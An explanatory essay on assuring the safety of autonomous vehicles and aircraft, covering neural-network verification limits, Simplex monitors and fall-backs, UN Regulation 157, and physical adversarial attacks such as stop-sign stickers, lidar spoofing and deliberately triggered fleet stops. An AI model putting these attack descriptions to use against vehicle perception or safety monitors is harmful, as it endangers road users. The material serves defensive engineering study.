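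ACAS Xu shows why the extra effort matters. After years in which researchers had used its networks to test verifiers on single-answer properties, Bak and Tran examined the closed loop in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (2022). They made generous assumptions: perfect sensors, aircraft that follow advice instantly, and an intruder that flies straight. They still found encounters in which the aircraft obeyed the networks and collided. The earlier proofs were correct. They simply did not include the property that an avoidance system exists to provide. (The networks were a research compression of a prototype, so this says nothing about versions of ACAS Xu in service.)

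### How much of this applies to a vehicle

A vandal's sticker makes large changes to a few pixels instead of spreading small changes over the whole picture, as the mathematical attacker does. Suppose a sticker covers 30 by 30 pixels of an ImageNet-sized picture and changes each colour value there by half its range. The size of this change, by the measure used in randomized smoothing, is 0.5 × √2,700, or about 26. That is 52 times the radius of 0.5 that Cohen and colleagues certified for about half their test images. A change of size 0.5 spread evenly over the picture would alter each colour value by a third of one step on the 0-to-255 scale.

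Fog also falls outside the limit, because it reduces contrast across the whole scene by far more than 3 per cent, and it occurs without an attacker. A spoofed lidar signal makes a laser scanner register objects that are not there. It adds points in space, so a bound on changes to camera pixels does not cover it. Yang and colleagues themselves noted that small pixel changes are only a small part of what an attacker might do, and that driving needs a much broader notion of robustness. Evidence of that broader robustness has to come from attack experiments on driving systems.

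Results for larger changes to the image are more encouraging in some respects. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 image classifiers on geometric patterns laid over the picture, simulated weather and blur, changes of artistic style and similar disturbances. The share of correct answers that the disturbances overturned was about 3 percentage points lower for classifiers with ten times more training data, and about 13 points lower for networks ten times larger. The best classifier lost 10 per cent of its correct answers on average. But the larger networks had often trained on more data too, so the two effects are hard to separate. The attackers had no access to the networks' workings, so in that respect the tests were easier for the classifiers than the CIFAR-10 ones.

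A network that Zimmerli and colleagues trained on overlaid patterns still worked when the patterns had new shapes, but not when they had new colours. Similarly, developers who train a vehicle against the stickers they have thought of might find that an attack using a different colour scheme still works.

How much standard accuracy is worth giving up also depends on how often attacks happen. Given the same extra images, the ordinary network of Raghunathan and colleagues correctly classified 96.4 per cent of clean pictures and 0.3 per cent of attacked ones, while the robust network correctly classified 91.8 and 58.5 per cent. The robust network therefore makes fewer errors overall only if more than about 7 per cent of the pictures are under attack. Few cars will meet altered signs that often, and Yang and colleagues worried that designers would therefore forgo robustness altogether. But counting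 errors is too crude, because an attacker can pick the one junction where a missed stop sign is deadly and use the same trick on every car with the same software.

Proofs are also limited to properties that someone can write down. This is fairly easy for ACAS Xu, whose inputs are distances, angles and speeds, but no one can write a formula for all the arrangements of a million pixels that show a pedestrian. Verifiers of image classifiers therefore prove only that the answer stays the same for all small changes to a particular picture. If the network mistakes that picture for an empty road, the proof shows that it makes the same mistake on every slightly changed version.

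Even when the property is well chosen, a proof applies only to the verifier's model of the network, which usually assumes exact arithmetic. Real chips round their results, and Jia and Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) that rounding can produce wrong answers that a verifier had ruled out. Retraining the network also voids the proof, although a computer can rerun the verification far more quickly than a fleet can repeat a million kilometres of driving. Because of these limits, many engineers prefer to leave the complex network unverified and verify a simpler monitor that can override it.

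## How fall-back systems are designed and what can be proved about them

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha developed for control systems. It has four parts. A complex controller, which may be an unverified neural network, does the driving or flying. A back-up controller does something much simpler, such as braking in a straight line. A monitor checks the machine's state and the complex controller's latest command against a safety boundary. A switching rule then sends the machine either that command or the back-up's.

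Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that the safety proof covers only the monitor, the back-up and the switch. Engineers can therefore change the complex controller without repeating the proof. They still have to remeasure how often the back-up interrupts a journey, because the change can affect that.

### Which states are safe

In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour meets the requirement not to touch the wall, but no controller can stop it from crashing. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) therefore separates admissible states, which meet every safety constraint now, from recoverable states, from which the back-up can keep the system safe indefinitely. The system has to switch to the back-up while its state is still recoverable.

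For a car approaching a wall, the recoverable states have a simple formula. Let d be the distance to the wall, v the speed and a the deceleration the brakes can deliver. The car can stop in time if

v² ≤ 2ad

Under full braking, each metre travelled reduces both v² and 2ad by 2a, so the difference between the two sides of the inequality stays the same. If the inequality holds when braking starts, it holds until the car stops.

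The switching rule repeats three steps in every control cycle:

1. Take the current state and the complex controller's command.
2. Predict the state one cycle later if the machine carries out that command.
3. If the predicted state is recoverable, pass the command on. Otherwise, use the back-up.

A machine that starts in a recoverable state stays in one, because the rule passes only commands that lead to another recoverable state, and the back-up always keeps the machine in recoverable states.

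Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), its brakes slow it at 6 m/s² and each cycle lasts 0.1 seconds. It needs 33.3 metres to stop. When the wall is 36 metres away, one more cycle at the same speed brings the car to 34 metres, which still leaves enough room to stop. At 34 metres, another cycle would bring it to 32, which is too close, so the back-up system applies the brakes and the car stops 0.7 metres short of the wall.

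Few machines have such a simple formula. Engineers can calculate a region of recoverable states in advance, which makes the on-board check very quick. But for a complicated machine the calculation may be impossible, or may yield a region much smaller than the true one. The alternative is to simulate the back-up manoeuvre on board in every cycle and check that it hits nothing and ends in a known safe state, such as a standstill. This needs more computing power, and the prediction is less accurate for longer manoeuvres. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) finds the same trade-off among published switching rules, where checks that look one cycle ahead need little computation but become conservative when the region calculated in advance is restrictive.

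Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) showed in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that on-board checking allows even the back-up to be an unverified neural network. In such designs, the back-up proposes a complete plan that ends in a safe state, and a checker examines it. If a new plan fails the check, the machine follows the last plan that passed. In one case study, groups of simulated F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks provably avoided colliding with one another, even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands.

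### Switching too early or too late

The car in the example stopped in time because its brakes delivered 6 m/s². On a damp road that allows only 5 m/s², it would brake from 34 metres and hit the wall at 28 km/h. Designers can guard against this by basing the rule on 5 m/s², so that the back-up takes over at 40 metres and the car stops in time on both surfaces. But the back-up then also takes over at 40 metres on a dry road, even when the driving program would have steered round the wall at 37 metres.

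The safety margin is therefore another threshold, like the detector's in the first section: a larger margin prevents more collisions but causes more needless stops. A better estimate of the road's grip would reduce both. Without one, the designer has to choose the weakest braking that the proof will cover.

The rule for returning control to the complex controller also matters, because a longer wait makes the return safer but prolongs the interruption. If the complex controller takes over again as soon as the state looks safe, it may cause the same violation a moment later, and the two controllers can alternate many times a second. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) warns that such switching can make a system unstable even when each controller is stable by itself, and sets a minimum time that the back-up must stay in charge. Other designs keep the back-up in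 charge until a person has assessed the problem.

A gentler method is a filter that changes the command only as much as necessary. If the driving program commands an acceleration of 1 m/s² and safety requires braking at 2 m/s² or more, the filter brakes at exactly 2 m/s² instead of the full 6 m/s². Hobbs and colleagues describe such filters as smoother than a switch, but the filters are more complex and generally need more computing power.

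### How far ahead a car must detect obstacles

The calculations above took the distance to the wall as known. A real car has to detect the obstacle first, and it keeps moving during the delay t before the brakes act. It can stop within a guaranteed detection range R if

vt + v²/(2a) ≤ R

The first term is the distance covered during the delay and the second is the braking distance. Solving for the highest safe speed gives

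v = √((at)² + 2aR) − at

With a = 6 m/s² and t = 0.5 seconds, the limits are:

| Guaranteed detection range | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| 100 m | 114 km/h |
| 50 m | 78 km/h |
| 30 m | 58 km/h |
| 10 m | 30 km/h |

The relevant sensor range is the distance at which detection is certain, which may be far shorter than the distance at which the sensor usually works.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) applies the same reasoning to cars that drive themselves within a lane on roads with no pedestrians or cyclists and with a barrier between opposing traffic. It requires a forward detection range of at least 46 metres for a top speed of 60 km/h, 90 metres for 100 km/h and 150 metres for 130 km/h, based on braking at 5 m/s². At 130 km/h, braking alone takes 130 metres, so the remaining 20 metres allow about half a second for detection and for the brakes to respond. If rain or a slippery road reduces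 detection range or grip, the system must lower its maximum speed.

### A detector with a proof

Perception is often the part that fails. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, reviewed four fatal crashes with public investigation reports. In three, the automation did not detect a truck, a semi-trailer and a roadside crash cushion, respectively. In the fourth, it ignored a pedestrian after changing how it classified her. A monitor that relied on the same detections would not have detected these failures.

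Perception Simplex therefore gives the monitor its own detector, which uses geometry instead of machine learning. A lidar sends out a vertical stack of laser beams. The line between the points where two neighbouring beams land is nearly flat on a level road, but steep on the back of a lorry. If the line's angle changes by more than 10 degrees from one pair of points to the next, the detector registers an obstacle. It doesn't classify the obstacle, since a car can avoid it without knowing what it is.

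Engineers can work out when this method must succeed. The beams spread apart with distance, so a low object far away may lie between two of them. Detection is certain if

y ≥ kx + b

where y is the obstacle's height, x is its distance, and k and b depend on the lidar and the settings of the algorithm. If k were 0.03 and b were 0.1 metres, for example, the detector would be certain to find an obstacle 0.75 metres high at up to 21.7 metres, and one 1.5 metres high at up to 46.7 metres.

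For a given minimum obstacle height, this condition determines the range R, and the stopping formula then gives the maximum speed. Bansal and colleagues proved that, below this speed, the car always avoids stationary obstacles of at least that height, even if its main software misses them. For the rear of a saloon car, 0.75 metres high, and braking at 7.5 m/s², the limit was 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h. This speed corresponds to a guaranteed detection range of about 21 metres. If detection had been guaranteed over the simulated lidar's full range of 100 metres, the limit would have been about 139 km/h.

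The proof assumes that the brakes work, that data arrive on time and that each beam returns from the first solid thing it meets. The last assumption fails in haze and fog. By the paper's rule of thumb, haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth, so a lidar with a range of 100 metres would reach 10 metres in haze and 1 metre in dense fog. With the braking and delay used in the table above, a car would have to slow to 30 km/h in haze and to less than 6 km/h in dense fog.

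A less obvious gap is that the proof covers the software step that separates obstacles from the ground, but not the later steps that remove false detections and draw boundaries round objects. Those later steps make the car brake for nothing less often, but a filter might in principle delete a real obstacle.

Bansal and colleagues also tested the detector on recordings from Waymo, the robotaxi company. They chose 16 clear-weather scenes at random, containing 7,565 instances of obstacles that posed a collision risk. An automatic comparison with the labels counted 7,402 as detected. The team inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the detector had missed none, because in 153 cases the label was larger than the object or out of place, and in ten the detector had split one vehicle in two. This is good evidence that the geometry works in clear weather, though the final count depends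 on the developers' judgement.

The 2,400 simulated runs varied the initial speed and the distance to a stopped vehicle. In some runs the stopped vehicle was hidden from the main software, and in others the car braked from the start, which is the best any fall-back could do. Below 17.71 m/s the outcomes were identical. Above that speed, the car crashed more often when the stopped vehicle was hidden than when the car braked from the start.

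The speed limit was based on an assumed worst-case computing delay of 0.01 seconds, but the safety software's slowest measured times add up to 0.048 seconds. Using that figure lowers the limit by only about 1 km/h, but the difference shows that a correct theorem can give a slightly wrong speed when an input is too optimistic.

### Letting the monitor use the learned system

Perception Simplex treats everything near the car's path as a possible reason to brake, including a vehicle parked in the next lane. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, tried to reduce these needless stops by letting the verified safety layer and the learned driving system exchange information. Their action-selection algorithm works as follows:

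1. The learned system proposes an action. If it meets the safety constraints, the car carries it out.
2. If it doesn't, the safety layer sends those constraints, such as the position of a missed obstacle, to the learned system and requests another action.
3. If the new action meets the constraints, the car carries it out.
4. Otherwise the safety layer brakes.

The theorem is that the algorithm always selects a safe action. Its proof is short because the first two possible actions have to pass the check and the third is safe by assumption. Nearly all the difficulty is in the assumptions. The check must never approve an unsafe action. The car must start in a state from which a safe action exists, and that action must lead to another such state. The safety layer must also stay within the conditions for which engineers verified it. The theorem treats the car's state as fixed during the exchange,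 so a real design needs a margin for the time the exchange takes. If the learned system needed 0.1 seconds to find another action, a car at 17 m/s would travel 1.7 metres in that time.

The safety layer also takes lane boundaries from the learned system. It brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator for those in adjacent lanes, and ignores the rest. Safety standards traditionally forbid a verified component to rely on unverified machine learning, but Bansal and colleagues proved that this reliance preserves the original guarantee if lane detection and obstacle detection don't depend on each other's output. The guarantee covers the case in which obstacle detection fails and lane detection works. They ruled out using any function that feeds into obstacle detection, because one fault could then cause errors in both the main detector and the safety layer.

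If both functions fail, the exchange of information adds risk. If an error in either one causes an accident half the time, and a lane error misleads the safety layer half the time, the paper's formulas give an accident probability of 50 per cent with Perception Simplex, 62.5 per cent with Synergistic Simplex and 75 per cent with no safety layer. Bansal and colleagues accept this because a car with faulty lane detection is dangerous anyway. That is reasonable for a car drifting into oncoming traffic, but less so when a small lane error causes the car to release the accelerator instead of making an emergency stop. In their main experiment, both functions also came from one end-to-end model using the same camera and lidar data, so low sun could impair both at once even if neither depended on the other's output.

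The main experiment used CARLA, a driving simulator. The team recorded the learned system's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present, so that the car drove as if it had missed the obstacle. Each of three systems made ten runs with the obstacle in its own lane and ten with it in a neighbouring lane:

| System | Runs with a collision, own lane | Routes completed, own lane | Routes completed, neighbouring lane | Average time for completed routes, neighbouring lane |
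|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

No system hit the obstacle in the neighbouring lane. With the lane information, the car completed most of the journeys that Perception Simplex had abandoned, although it still took about 50% longer than the unprotected system. The end-to-end model could not accept constraints, so the team tested the request for a new action separately in another simulator, nuPlan. In that test, the car got past the obstacle in 29 of 39 runs, because the planner sometimes changed lanes before the safety layer had to brake. Nobody has yet tested both directions of communication in one vehicle.

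The collision figures are weak evidence without the proof, because a system that crashed in a quarter of such encounters would still have a 6 per cent chance of completing ten without a crash. The proof assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are either stationary or moving away from the car. This makes it useful on a divided motorway, but it doesn't cover a pedestrian stepping into the road or an oncoming vehicle.

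### Where a failing car should go

Braking in lane is the easiest fall-back to verify, and often not the safest. A fail-safe design moves to a harmless state when a part fails, as a lift does when its brakes clamp on. A fail-operational design keeps working after the failure, at least long enough to reach a better place. The options for a road vehicle need different amounts of working equipment:

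| Fall-back | What must still work | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Handover to a driver | The automation until the driver is ready, and an alert driver | A late or mistaken response |
| Stopping in lane | Brakes and warning lights | A collision from behind, or blocked emergency vehicles |
| Pulling over | Steering, sensing to the side and rear, and a free space | A second collision on the way |
| Continuing in a degraded mode | Some of the sensors, and a correct estimate of what they can still detect | Driving faster than the remaining equipment allows |
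| Remote assistance | A radio link and an available operator | Delay, a lost connection or an intruder |

The best fall-back depends on the failure. A car that has lost its rear sensors can stop in lane but cannot judge whether a lane change is safe. Pulling over safely also requires the car to detect what is around and beneath it. In 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian trapped under it while pulling over. A car in a degraded mode can use the stopping formula again to recalculate its maximum safe speed. If one lidar fails and the guaranteed range drops from 50 to 30 metres, the car has to slow from 78 to 58 km/h. Remote assistance suits a stationary car that cannot work out how to pass an obstacle such as a fallen tree. It is too slow for an emergency, since a car at 50 km/h covers 28 metres in the two seconds an operator might take to look at the picture.

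UN Regulation No. 157 combines the first three options. Its sequence for an unresponsive driver is:

| Time | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Asks the driver to take over, with a visual signal and a sound or vibration, and keeps driving |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Escalates the warning and includes a vibration |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, turns on the hazard lights and brakes, aiming for no more than 4 m/s² |
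| Standstill | Switches the automation off and stays put until someone moves it manually |

At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 metres in ten seconds, and braking at 4 m/s² takes another nine seconds and 163 metres. The automation may therefore have to keep working for 19 seconds and more than half a kilometre after it requests help, although the car may slow down during the wait, which would shorten the distance. When a limit is foreseeable, such as the car's motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it.

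After a severe failure, such as the loss of the power supply or a failure in the brakes, the car may start the manoeuvre immediately and brake harder than 4 m/s². Under the United Nations regulation, the system may then no longer meet all its other requirements, but it must still aim to let the driver take over safely.

The manoeuvre should end in the place that reduces risk most under the circumstances. Manufacturers may set a top speed above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during the manoeuvre, for instance to reach the hard shoulder. The car should normally wait three seconds before starting to change lanes, and should not make an approaching driver brake harder than 3.7 m/s². The limit for an ordinary lane change is 3.0 m/s², so the car may disturb other traffic slightly more to reach a better stopping place.

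All of this depends on someone being in the driver's seat. The car has to confirm that the driver is available by detecting at least two signs, such as blinking or head movements, within the last 30 seconds. A robotaxi has no driver, so its own equipment has to carry out the entire fall-back. The 2026 UN rules address this situation.

### Spare parts that fail together

A fail-operational car needs redundancy, which means more than one way to perform an essential function. If each of two sensors has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in a million. But if one failure in twenty comes from a cause that disables both, such as a power fault, the chance rises to about 51 in a million. A third sensor of the same type hardly helps if the shared cause disables it too.

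Adding identical computers is especially weak protection against software errors, because every copy contains the same error. Bansal and colleagues recommend a backup that does the job in a different way, as aircraft do when they combine satellite positioning with inertial navigation, which tracks movement from on-board measurements of acceleration and rotation. Their lidar detector follows this principle by using a different algorithm from the main software, but it would not help if both relied on the same lidar and it failed.

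The fall-back can also share a fault with the system it protects. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design only protects against faults in the complex controller. The monitor and the back-up must still run correctly, and if they share a computer with the complex controller, a crash of that computer will stop them too. Engineers therefore look for common causes of failure before they rely on a back-up. Farrell and colleagues report that the team behind the mine-inspection drone did such a search, known as a dependent failure analysis.

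The choice of how to combine two independent detectors again involves a trade-off between missed obstacles and false stops. Suppose each detector misses 1 per cent of obstacles and causes one false stop every 100 hours. If the car brakes when either detector registers an obstacle, it misses 0.01 per cent of obstacles but makes two false stops every 100 hours. If it brakes only when both agree, false stops almost disappear, but it misses nearly 2 per cent of obstacles.

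### Machines with no safe stop

An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so its safe state has to be a kind of motion. Hobbs and colleagues describe back-up systems that guide an aircraft into a circle it can keep flying, or a spacecraft into an orbit where it never meets another spacecraft. These states last only as long as the aircraft has fuel or the spacecraft stays in its orbit.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter is a monitor and back-up of this type, with a human pilot as the complex controller. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. If the path plus a safety margin meets the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It always uses this manoeuvre instead of calculating the best one for each case.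 Engineers could verify this manoeuvre in advance, and pilots recognised it from their training.

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. Auto GCAS, which had entered service less than two years earlier, pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. This shows that the system can work in a real emergency, but calculating a failure rate would also require counts of the dives in which it acted too late and the flights in which it pulled up unnecessarily. Hobbs and colleagues mention a reliability of 98 per cent and report that knowing the figure increased test pilots' trust.

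The designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, so a system that intervened earlier might have saved fewer people. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and began recovering when they felt they had to. From the results, the designers classed an automatic recovery as a nuisance if it began 1.5 seconds or more before the last moment at which a recovery would just scrape the ground. That left the system a 1.5-second window in which to act without interfering with the pilot or hitting the ground. For low flying, pilots can also choose a setting with smaller margins, which gives less protection.

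Auto GCAS does not act if a subsystem it relies on has failed. This prevents a bad recovery, such as rolling upside down and pulling towards the ground because of a navigation fault, but leaves the aircraft unprotected from the ground collision the system is meant to prevent. A car's monitor can respond to its own failure by stopping the car, but an aircraft can't stop in flight.

Walking robots can stop, but they usually have to keep moving to do it. Engineers often model one as a weight balanced on a light leg. To come to rest, the robot has to put its foot ahead of its centre of mass by the distance

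v × √(h/g)

where v is its speed, h the height of the centre of mass and g the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 m/s². With the centre of mass 0.9 metres up, a robot walking at 1 m/s needs a step of 0.3 metres, and one running at 2.5 m/s needs 0.76 metres. If its legs cannot reach that far in time, it needs several steps, and if something blocks the landing spot, it may fall whatever the controller does.

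Cutting the power makes the joints of many such robots go limp, and a body falling freely from 0.9 metres reaches the floor in 0.4 seconds. A better fall-back takes the final step, lowers the robot to the ground and only then switches off the motors. An ordinary emergency-stop button cuts the power immediately, which may be right if the robot's arm is crushing someone but wrong if a person is standing beneath the robot. Designers may therefore need to provide both a controlled stop and an immediate power cut, which leaves a person under stress to choose between them.

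### Fall-backs as targets

An attacker may be able to cause trouble just by triggering a fall-back. If a geometric detector is certain to find any object 0.75 metres high within 21 metres, a vandal can reliably stop the car with a cardboard box of that height. The proof was possible because the detector doesn't classify objects, but this also means that it treats the box like a concrete block. An attacker who could create a convincing fake lidar signal could stop the car without a physical object, and Bansal and colleagues excluded such signals from their guarantee.

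Holding the car at a standstill makes such an attack more effective. Under UN Regulation No. 157, the driver has to move the car manually after a minimum risk manoeuvre, and has to restart it before using the automation again. This is a sensible way to keep a faulty system from driving off, and it is little trouble for an attentive driver. In a driverless fleet, a similar rule would require a remote operator to deal with every stop an attacker provoked. Suppose 50 operators look after 1,000 cars and each case takes three minutes. If an attacker stops 500 cars at once, the last will not be cleared for half an hour, and some may be blocking a junction or a fire station.

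Requiring two different sensors to agree before an emergency stop would make false stops harder to provoke, but an attacker could then prevent braking by hiding a real obstacle from just one sensor. Letting either sensor trigger a stop would make obstacles harder to hide but false stops easier to provoke. The designer has to judge which attack is easier and which does more harm. The best design may be to stop on one sensor's evidence at low speed but require both to agree at motorway speed, where sudden braking is more dangerous.

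The radio link for remote assistance creates a similar choice. If the car stops whenever it loses the link, anyone with a jammer can immobilize it, but if it keeps driving, it may be unable to get help when it needs it. An intruder who gains access to the operators' system could also send false instructions to many cars at once. One precaution is to treat remote instructions like those of any other unverified controller, so that the on-board monitor can reject a command to drive into an obstacle. However, operators are often most useful when the monitor is wrong, such as when a car refuses to move because of a plastic bag. Letting operators override the monitor would allow them to get the car moving again, but an intruder in their system could then override it too.

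UN Regulation No. 157 requires that cyber-attacks not impair the automation, and manufacturers demonstrate this by complying with UN Regulation No. 155 on cyber security. The approval authority also spot-checks threats in the safety analysis.

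## What attack experiments on models and vehicles found

Proofs about small pixel changes and braking distances don't cover most of the ways someone might interfere with a vehicle. *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (Curran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) divides attacks on sensors into indirect and direct ones. An indirect attack changes the surroundings, for example by adding a pattern to a road sign. A direct attack sends a false signal into the sensor, for example by firing a laser at a lidar. Attackers can also bypass the sensors and get in through the vehicle's radio links or software.

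| Target | Means of attack | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Printed patterns, projected images, infrared light | The car misses a sign or pedestrian, or detects a sign that isn't there |
| Lidar | Laser pulses, specially shaped objects | Obstacles vanish from the data or appear in it |
| Radar | Jamming or imitation signals | No distance readings, or wrong ones |
| Satellite positioning | Jamming or imitation signals | No position, or a wrong one |
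| Communications | Blocked or forged messages | Remote assistance fails, or the car receives false instructions |
| In-vehicle networks | Malicious software or messages | False sensor data or commands reach the controls |

Most of the experiments below concern cameras, partly because a printed pattern is cheap to make. Beyond road signs, *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) lists work on attacks on vehicle detection, lane detection, lidar perception, mapping and the prediction of other road users' paths.

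Adding a second kind of sensor protects against many of these attacks, but not if the attacker can alter the data after both sensors have collected it. Curran and colleagues describe an experiment in which malicious firmware changed sensor data while Apollo 7.0, Baidu's open-source driving program, was running. The changes led to emergency braking or collisions whether Apollo used lidar alone or combined it with cameras.

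The best-known attack through communications and in-vehicle networks was in 2015, when security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over its mobile-phone connection and disabled its transmission on a motorway. The manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The Jeep had a human driver, who could at least steer to the side of the road.

### A stop sign with stickers

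Much of the research on road signs goes back to *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017). The team designed black and white stickers to resemble graffiti and to make a classifier mistake a stop sign for a 45 mph speed limit sign. The stickers had to work from many distances and angles, so the team chose a pattern that misled the classifier across a set of photographs of the sign.

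In the laboratory, the attack worked from all 15 camera positions, 5 to 40 feet from the sign. The team then drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph while recording on a smartphone, and gave the classifier every tenth frame. The classifier identified the altered sign as a speed limit sign in 84.8 per cent of these frames. It had identified an unaltered sign correctly in every frame.

The conditions favoured the attackers, who had built the classifier, knew its inner workings and cropped each picture by hand so that the sign filled it. When a program chose the crop partly at random, the classifier reported the speed limit the attackers wanted in about 70 per cent of pictures, though it still misread about 90 per cent overall. Some attacks also succeeded only narrowly. In a picture taken from one position, the classifier gave the speed limit a score of 0.37 and the stop sign 0.31, so a car that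 ignored low scores might have reported no sign.

A car's software also has a harder task than this classifier, because it has to find the sign in a whole street scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) states its finding in its title. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), which moves the sticker from the sign to the camera, accepted that finding and added that attacks on digital images often fail in physical space. But Eykholt and colleagues reported that an improved version of their method could fool YOLO, a widely used detector.

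Attacks on sign-recognition models have become harder to notice since then. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) confined the attack pattern to the edge of the sign, leaving the number or arrow clear to drivers, and reached success rates of up to 90 per cent. None of these figures establishes whether the cars people buy are equally easy to mislead.

### Four production cars

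Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested that on four 2023 and 2024 car models, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. They agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which result belonged to which car. All four cars show recognised signs to the driver. The team counted an attack as successful if the car failed to show the sign when the driver needed it, so the test covered the display but not braking.

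Wang and colleagues chose three published attacks meant to hide a sign, including the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues. All three had worked on models other than the ones they were designed for. The original teams had not released their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks and tested them on the original kinds of model. Two performed about as well as originally reported and the third did better, so later failures are unlikely to be due to poor copying.

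The attackers in this test knew nothing about the cars' software. They designed each pattern against one of two publicly available detectors and then tried it on the cars. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits and one recognised both, which makes five functions to attack. Five functions, three attacks and two detectors give 30 combinations, and the team ran each one three times:

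| Car and function | Combinations tested | Combinations that hid the sign | Car remembers a vanished sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | 6 | 0 | No |
| Car 2, stop sign | 6 | 2 | Yes |
| Car 2, speed limit | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| Car 3, speed limit | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| Car 4, speed limit | 6 | 0 | Yes |

Twenty-eight combinations had no effect in any run. The other two, both known patterns tested on Car 2, hid a stop sign in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, against an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers' tests on unfamiliar models. Averages like these can overstate or understate the risk to a particular car, and the 6.67 per cent figure understates it for Car 2.

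The published success rates also predicted poorly which attacks would work on the cars. The sticker method had succeeded in only 18.9 per cent of attempts against unfamiliar models, but it was one of the two methods that worked on Car 2. The method with the highest published rate, 89.8 per cent, failed on every car.

With only three runs per combination, a single zero is weak evidence, because an attack that works 63 per cent of the time would still fail three times in a row in one case out of 20. The 28 zeros together are much stronger evidence. More runs would have been hard to arrange, because testing each car already took over two hours and the team wanted the same sunlight throughout. They tested only on sunny afternoons, on the roof of a car park, at 5 mph.

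Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That seems generous, because the estimate includes every car sold by five brands, and the team tested one model from each of four.

### Why a remembered sign changes the odds

One possible reason for the failures is what Wang and colleagues call spatial memorization. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot where it had been. Three of the four cars still acted on the sign, keeping it in memory until they had passed its position. Ordinary object tracking keeps a lost object for about three seconds at most.

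This makes hiding a sign much harder. If the car has m separate chances to detect the sign, and the attack works with probability h₁ at the first, h₂ at the second and so on, then

chance of hiding the sign = h₁ × h₂ × … × hₘ

A single failure is enough for the car to detect the sign and remember it. Faking a sign is the reverse, because a single success is enough. If a₁ to aₘ are the chances that the car detects the fake at each moment, then

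chance of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × … × (1 − aₘ)

If a hiding attack has a 90 per cent chance of working at each of ten independent moments, its chance of working at all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent. A faking attack needs to work only once, so even with a 10 per cent chance at each moment, it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. Once is enough because the system remembers the signs it detects. This memory protects the driver when a lorry blocks the view of a real sign, but it also preserves a false sign that the camera registered for an instant.

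A designer can require more than one detection before the car remembers a sign. With the same figures, the results are:

| Detections required, out of ten moments | Hiding succeeds | Faking succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 65% |
| 2 | 74% | 26% |
| 3 | 93% | 7% |

If a car must detect a sign more times before accepting it, the car will accept fewer false signs, but more real signs will stay hidden from it. The best rule may depend on the road, as it may when two sensors must agree before the car brakes.

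Like a pedestrian detector's successive frames, the ten moments are not really independent. If all ten always had the same outcome, hiding would succeed 90 per cent of the time and faking 10 per cent. The true success rate therefore lies between 35 and 90 per cent for hiding, and between 10 and 65 per cent for faking.

Wang and colleagues applied their formulas to measurements on research models, with the attacker given full knowledge of the model. The sticker method hid a stop sign in every frame from 25 to 30 metres away but in only 10 per cent of frames from 5 to 10 metres. Its average was 56.8 per cent, which earlier papers would have reported as the success rate. When Wang and colleagues allowed for memory, their estimate fell to 6.6 per cent. The hiding version of another method scored 45.1 per cent and the faking version 87.6 per cent.

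The formula also suggests that attacks would succeed more often on a real road than in the car-park test. At 5 mph a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres before a sign, and at 35 mph about three. If remembering a sign takes one second, the slow car has 22 chances to detect it and the fast car has three. An attack that succeeds at each chance with 90 per cent probability would then hide the sign from the slow car in 10 per cent of approaches and from the fast car in 73 per cent.

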